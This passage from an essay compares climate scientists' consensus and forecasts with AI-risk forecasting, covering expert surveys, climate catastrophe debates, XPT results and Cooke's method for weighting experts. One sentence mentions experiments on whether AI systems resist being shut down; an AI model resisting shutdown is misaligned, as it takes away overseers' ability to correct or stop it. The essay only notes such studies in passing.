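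Statisticians are still finding faults in climate models. *Testing the historic tracking of climate models* (2016) reports that 22 models matched the general rise in past temperatures, but the gap between the models and the observations tended to wander instead of returning to a stable level. This is a reason to look for missing processes in the models, but not to go back to forecasting no change, which has done worse.

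### Why climate experts' agreement is better evidence

*The consensus on the consensus* describes a survey of Earth scientists that compared answers by field and climate expertise. Of the 3,146 people who took part, 82% said that human activity contributes significantly to changes in global temperature. Among 77 climate specialists who published mainly on climate change, 75 said so. Fewer than half of the economic geologists agreed. A follow-up survey in 2021 found about 91% agreement among Earth scientists in general and nearly 99% among confirmed climate experts.

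On its own, this pattern is open to the same objection as agreement among people who study AI risk. The odds of agreement were about 4.6 to 1 among all the Earth scientists and 37.5 to 1 among the specialists. The survey would have produced this result even if studying the climate changed nobody's mind, provided that scientists who already accepted human-caused warming were about eight times as likely as the others to become active climate researchers. That much selection is possible, so the survey can't show that expertise led to agreement.

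The main reason to trust the specialists is that others can check their claims. Laboratory measurements show that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. The mix of carbon isotopes in the air shows that much of the added carbon came from fossil fuels. Thermometers on land and at sea, satellites and retreating glaciers all show warming. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 kilometres up. A brighter Sun would have warmed both. Later measurements showed that the stratosphere had cooled.

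Any of these checks could have contradicted the specialists, whatever they believed when they chose their careers. AI researchers who have thought more about extinction also tend to be more worried, but they can't point to a similar set of results. Experiments can show whether an AI system resists being shut down, but none has yet tested whether such a system would defeat every attempt to stop it.

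### From warming to catastrophe

Climate scientists agree much less about how dangerous warming will be than about whether humans contribute to it. Lichter (2008), in *Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers*, reports that more than eight in ten American climate scientists believed that human activity contributes to warming. But only 41% expected climate change to pose a very great danger over the next 50 to 100 years, while 44% expected a moderate danger and 13% relatively little.

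Part of the uncertainty is physical. Wagner and Zeckhauser, in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty*, point out that researchers have failed for decades to rule out very high values of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. An unlikely amount of warming can still account for most of the risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that warming passes 4°C this century, and that this would give a 10% chance of catastrophe, compared with 0.1% if the warming is milder. The overall risk is

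0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.6%,

and more than four-fifths of it comes from the unlikely case. These numbers are invented, but they show where each kind of knowledge matters. A climate scientist can improve the 5%. Knowing the physics doesn't tell anyone whether the 10% should be 1% or 50%, because that depends on harvests, trade and war.

In the 2022 paper *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected these extreme cases. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of about a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of the systems people depend on. They wanted more research on how warming of 3°C or more might cause one through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease, but they didn't estimate how likely it was.

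Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already paid too much attention to extremes. Many studies assume very high emissions, which the critics thought had become implausible. Kemp and his colleagues answered that moderate emissions could still cause high warming if the climate turned out to be very sensitive.

Both sides knew the research, so neither could dismiss the other as uninformed. They could also both be right, since researchers may have run too many simulations of very high emissions and still have done too little work on how societies would collapse. Detailed disaster stories can inflate people's estimates of how likely disaster is, but Kemp and his colleagues were asking for research, and an unlikely danger can be worth studying.

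The XPT does little to settle this dispute. Superforecasters and experts made similar forecasts of how much the planet would warm, but the tournament had no separate question about deaths or extinction from climate change. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die, from any cause, within a five-year period before 2100, and the median expert gave 20%. Deaths from a famine caused by warming would count, but nobody can tell how much of either figure that risk accounts for.

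### Cooke's method for weighting experts

Climate researchers have also used a way to weight experts that doesn't depend on what they have read. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea, based on the judgements of 22 specialists. They combined the answers with a method developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, which gives experts more weight if they do well on test questions. It works as follows:

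1. The analyst writes questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst can find out but the experts don't know. An example would be how much ice a particular glacier lost in a recent year.
2. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the answer is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
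3. These values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers. The analyst counts how many answers fell into each.
4. The analyst calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. This probability is the expert's calibration score.
5. The analyst also scores how narrow the expert's ranges were. Experts who give very wide ranges are rarely wrong, but they don't tell anyone much.
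6. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum gets a weight of zero.
7. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities on the real question.

For step 4, let s be the share of answers in each of the four ranges, p the share that should be there, and N the number of questions. The analyst calculates

2N × Σ s · ln(s/p)

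and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose answers match the expected shares exactly gets zero, which gives a calibration score of 1.

Suppose three experts each answer 20 questions. For each expert, the true values that fall outside the 90% ranges are split evenly between above and below, and the rest are split evenly around the expert's middle values. The scores for narrowness are invented.

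| Expert | Answers outside the 90% range | Calibration | Narrowness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 45% |
| More precise | 4 | 0.62 | 2 | 55% |
| Overconfident | 10 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0% |

The method would give the overconfident expert no weight even if that expert had published more than the other two together. A careful outsider who had never studied glaciers would probably give very wide ranges, and would earn some weight for good calibration but little for precision. Specialists get credit for what they know only if it lets them give narrower ranges that still contain the answers.

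Bamber and his colleagues asked the specialists how much ice sheets would add to sea level if the world warmed by 2°C or 5°C by 2100. Their combined median was 26 cm for 2°C, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm, and 51 cm for 5°C, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. After including other causes of rising seas, the researchers concluded that a total rise of more than two metres was plausible in the hotter scenario, and estimated that this could displace up to 187 million people. So judging experts on test questions doesn't always favour reassuring forecasts.

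Cooke and his colleagues have found that the method usually beats giving every expert the same weight, but the decision analyst Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the advantage is much less clear when the method is scored on different test questions from the ones used to set the weights. The method also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the real one. That is easier to believe when both are about ice sheets than when the test is about recent measurements and the real question is about the collapse of civilisation.

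### How far the comparison with AI holds

The failed audit supports AI specialists who think general forecasting skill isn't enough. Green and Armstrong followed sensible rules and still recommended a forecast that did worse than every projection in the later test, mainly because they didn't understand how the projections worked. A superforecaster who assumes that AI progress will soon level off, without looking at what has been driving it, could make the same mistake. But Green and Armstrong were experts on forecasting methods without a proven record of accurate forecasts, so their failure is weaker evidence about superforecasters. Fildes and Kourentzes were also forecasting researchers, but they made a useful contribution because they had studied a climate model in detail.

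Superforecasters can reasonably reject a comparison with people who deny climate change. Climate modellers published projections that, over decades, proved more accurate than the simple alternative. People who expect an AI catastrophe have no similar record, so the success of climate models is no reason to trust their forecasts of extinction.

The dispute among Nordhaus's experts over the consequences of climate change is the closest match to the dispute over AI catastrophe, and nobody has settled it. The natural scientists resemble AI specialists, who know the source of the danger, and the economists resemble superforecasters, who may know more about how people respond to danger. An analyst could ask each group mainly about the part it understands. This would favour the superforecasters in Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report, where most of the disagreement was about how people would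 respond.

Cooke's method supports people who judge forecasters by track record rather than by what they have read, but it gives superforecasters less weight than many of those people would expect. Superforecasters would have to score well on questions about AI, whatever their record on elections and wars. If an analyst used the four AI results from the XPT as the test, the experts would score higher. Questions about climate technology would favour the superforecasters, but those are a poor test for a forecast about AI. Even a high score on such questions wouldn't show that an expert can tell very small risks apart.
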